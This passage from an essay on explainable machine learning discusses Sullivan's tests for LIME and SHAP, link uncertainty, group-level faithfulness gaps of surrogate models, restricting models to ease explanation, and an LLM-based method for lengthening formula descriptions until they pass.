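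Sullivan suggests several ways to test whether an explanation distorts only what doesn't matter. One, which she calls elimination, is to remove any combination of the features the explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the black box still gives the same decision.

The two-drug table shows why the test has to cover every combination. Suppose LIME gives both drugs a weight of zero for a patient who takes both. Removing both leaves the output at 0, so the explanation would pass if the tester only removed them together. But it fails the full test, because removing only one drug changes the output to 1. Twenty supposedly irrelevant features have more than a million combinations, so the full test takes a lot of computation, but a developer could test a random sample.

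Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP are at serious risk of failing as idealisations. She cites an earlier comparison in which the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and experiments in which researchers hid the most important feature from both LIME and SHAP. She didn't run the elimination test and knew of no experiment that used it, so her warning is well argued, but she had no measured failure rate to support it.

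She also considers using several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. This could help an engineer audit a model, but someone would have to decide how to combine conflicting explanations. Most other readers would probably find them confusing.

### Evidence that connects a model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand something else. She argues that the second depends less on the model's simplicity than on evidence that the model captures what happens in the world. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

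The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is simple but at first had little supporting evidence. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. The model showed that mild preferences could segregate a city, but not that they had done so anywhere. Many years passed before researchers found limited evidence that such preferences affect where people move.

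Sullivan then compares two neural networks that are equally hard to understand. One identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs of moles. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer, so the network can help them explain why a patient needs a biopsy.

The other network predicts from dating-site photographs whether someone is gay. With five photographs of each person, it scored an AUC of 91% for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones, so its accuracy was weak evidence for the theory.

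Sullivan's argument is a useful corrective for scientists who choose a simple model hoping to learn about the world. But the case for the melanoma network still depends on knowing that it uses the mole's appearance rather than something like the lighting. Sullivan thinks saliency maps can show this well enough, which is optimistic given how badly some of them did in tests. Sullivan qualifies the argument in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, adding that scientists need both stronger outside evidence and a more transparent model when mistakes would be more harmful.

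The argument is less useful to a rejected loan applicant, who wants to understand the lender's model itself. Sullivan accepts that opacity can prevent that kind of understanding. To help the applicant, developers have to say where the simplification fails, which users of the gas law already know about that law.

### Reporting where a surrogate fails

Suppose a lender tests a surrogate on 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom are under 25. The surrogate agrees with the lending model on 950 of them, or 95%. All 50 errors could still concern the younger group:

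| Applicants | Number | Surrogate agrees | Approved by the model | Approved by the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 10 | 60 |
| 25 or over | 900 | 900 (100%) | 540 | 540 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 550 | 600 |

For applicants under 25, the surrogate matches the model no more often than a coin toss would. In this example, the model approves 10% of younger applicants and 60% of older ones, while the surrogate approves 60% of both, so an auditor who studied only the surrogate would miss the large difference in treatment.

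The overall figure does limit how bad the result for a group can be:

highest possible error rate in a group = overall error rate / group's share of all cases

A surrogate that agrees with the original model on 95% of applicants could still disagree with it about everyone in a group that makes up 5% of applicants. Overall agreement would have to be at least 99.5% to guarantee that the surrogate disagrees with the model on at most 5% of a group that makes up 10% of applicants.

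Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues measured such differences in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), testing four explanation methods on two types of black box with data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and defendants. Faithfulness differed by up to 7% between groups and was up to 21% lower for disadvantaged groups than the overall average. The 7% is presumably an average over pairs of groups, because a group 21% below the overall average must differ by more than 21% from at least one other group. These gaps are large enough to matter, though smaller than the one in the lending example, which is the largest possible for its level of agreement.

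Balagopalan and colleagues propose reporting the maximum gap from the average, which is overall faithfulness minus faithfulness for the worst-served group. For the lender, this is 95 − 50 = 45 percentage points. They also prove that a surrogate misstates the difference in approval rates between two groups by the difference between its average errors for those groups, where a wrong approval counts as +1 and a wrong refusal as −1. Here the average error is 0.5 for younger applicants and 0 for older ones, so the surrogate hides a difference of 50 points.

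A useful report for the lender would therefore say:

- **Agreement:** 50% for applicants under 25 (95% confidence interval 40% to 60%) and 100% for applicants aged 25 or over (99.6% to 100%), measured on 1,000 applicants not used to build the surrogate.
- **Type of error:** in all 50 errors, the surrogate approves someone the model refuses.
- **Use:** the surrogate can predict the model's decisions for applicants aged 25 or over who resemble those tested. It should not be used for younger applicants or to compare approval rates.

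The report should add that matching decisions don't show that the surrogate uses the same features as the model.

Once the lender knows about the problem, it can fit a separate surrogate for younger applicants or stop using this one to explain decisions about them. Balagopalan and colleagues found that giving small or badly served groups more weight when fitting the surrogate reduced the gaps but did not eliminate them. The lender could also miss a group it didn't think to check. To look for such groups, it can train a small decision tree to predict where the surrogate and the model disagree.

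There is less evidence about whether readers would use such a report well. Balagopalan and colleagues found that larger gaps could make decisions less accurate for some groups, but they simulated the decisions. The apartment-price experiments are somewhat encouraging because people who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes better when warned that an apartment was unusual. But a warning about one case may be easier to act on than a table of error rates.

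### Training models that are easier to explain

A developer can also restrict the model so that a short explanation covers more of its behaviour. Günther and colleagues proved that explanations that are uninformative for less restricted models can be informative for sufficiently smooth functions and for trees of limited depth.

Smoothness lets the developer state how far an explanation holds. Suppose an explanation gives the slope of the predicted risk as one feature changes, and the slope itself changes by at most β per unit. If a reader uses the slope to predict the effect of changing the feature by d, then

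error ≤ β · d² / 2

If the feature runs from 0 to 1 and β is 4, the prediction is accurate to within two percentage points for changes of up to 0.1. Reducing β to 1 extends this range to 0.2. The developer could print the range beside the explanation, much as textbooks give the conditions under which the gas law applies.

Limiting the depth of the trees in a boosted model limits how many features can interact on the scale where the trees' outputs are added. If each path through a tree has at most two splits, interactions on that scale involve at most two features, so terms for single features and pairs can describe the whole model, although there may be too many pairs for anyone to read.

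These restrictions are safe only if the real pattern is also smooth or has few interactions. A smooth model can miss a sudden change, as one did in the intensive-care data. Its slope then explains the model faithfully, but the model is less accurate. The case for restricting models is also mostly mathematical so far, since the theorem doesn't show that the resulting explanations help readers make better decisions.

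### Lengthening an explanation until it passes

Another approach is to start with a short explanation and add detail only if it fails a test. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, tried this on formulas found by symbolic regression. One language model described a formula in words, and another tried to reconstruct the formula from the description. The description passed if the outputs of the original and reconstructed formulas never differed by more than 2% of the outcome's standard deviation on 200 sampled inputs. If it failed, the system prompted for a more detailed description.

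The researchers ran this procedure 250 times on five datasets, and 84.0% of the runs produced a description that passed. Their percentages imply these numbers of runs:

| Least detail that passed | Runs |
|---|---|
| overall trend | 10 |
| each term and its direction | 133 |
| relative size of the effects | 33 |
| curves and interactions | 23 |
| every term in full | 11 |
| none passed | 40 |

The test is stricter than reporting average agreement, because one large error is enough to fail. If the lender's surrogate had to match the model on all of 200 randomly chosen applicants, it would have about a 1 in 28,000 chance of passing with its 5% error rate. The test can still miss rare errors. A surrogate that was wrong for half the people in a group making up 1% of applicants would pass about 37% of the time.

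Larger formulas needed only slightly more detailed descriptions. The correlation between a formula's size and the level of detail required was 0.28, so size accounted for about 8% of the variation. The formulas were all small (3 to 17 parts), which may have weakened the relationship. On four of the five datasets, the level required varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between different formulas, so much of the variation came from the language models.

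The names of the levels also make the descriptions sound simpler than they must have been. Nobody can work out a formula's exact numbers from a list of terms and their directions, so either the 133 descriptions that passed at that level included more than this, or the second model guessed well. That model also got a second attempt after being told how far off its first one was, which is help an ordinary reader wouldn't have.

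Mayrhuber and colleagues didn't test whether people could understand the descriptions, and list this as future work. Their method checks only whether a description is faithful to the formula. On one dataset, the formulas explained only 12% to 30% of the variation in the data, yet 90% of runs produced a description that passed. The method is promising for catching fluent but wrong descriptions of a known formula. It would be harder to apply to a large neural network, where a description that passed might be too long to read.

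### Judging an explanation by its task

Elgin's view implies that whether an explanation is good enough depends on what it is for. The lender's surrogate is adequate for predicting decisions about applicants aged 25 or over. It gives a rough estimate of how many loans the model will approve, predicting 600 when the model approves 550. For an audit of how the model treats younger applicants, it is worse than no explanation.

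Sullivan makes a similar point about recourse, which means telling people what they could do to get a different decision. Suppose a model refused a young applicant mainly because of her age, but would approve her if she paid off a debt. "Pay off the debt" is good advice and can properly leave out her age, which she can't change. But if the lender gave the debt as the reason for the refusal, that would hide possible discrimination.

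Advice also has to account for how features affect one another in the world. A lender might tell an applicant that a higher income would get him approved. But if he changed jobs to earn more, his length of employment would fall to zero, and the model might reject him again. The lender's statement would faithfully describe what the model does when only income changes, but it would be bad advice.

Sullivan's framework is conceptual, but some experiments with readers have tested how explanations affect performance on a task. The heat maps shown to clinicians might have passed a test of faithfulness, but they did little to reduce reliance on a biased model. Marked paths through mazes did reduce over-reliance.

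The result of such a test applies only to the task and the kind of user tested. An explanation that helps a bank's engineers find errors may not help a customer decide what to do next, so the bank would have to test it with customers before putting it in a letter to them.
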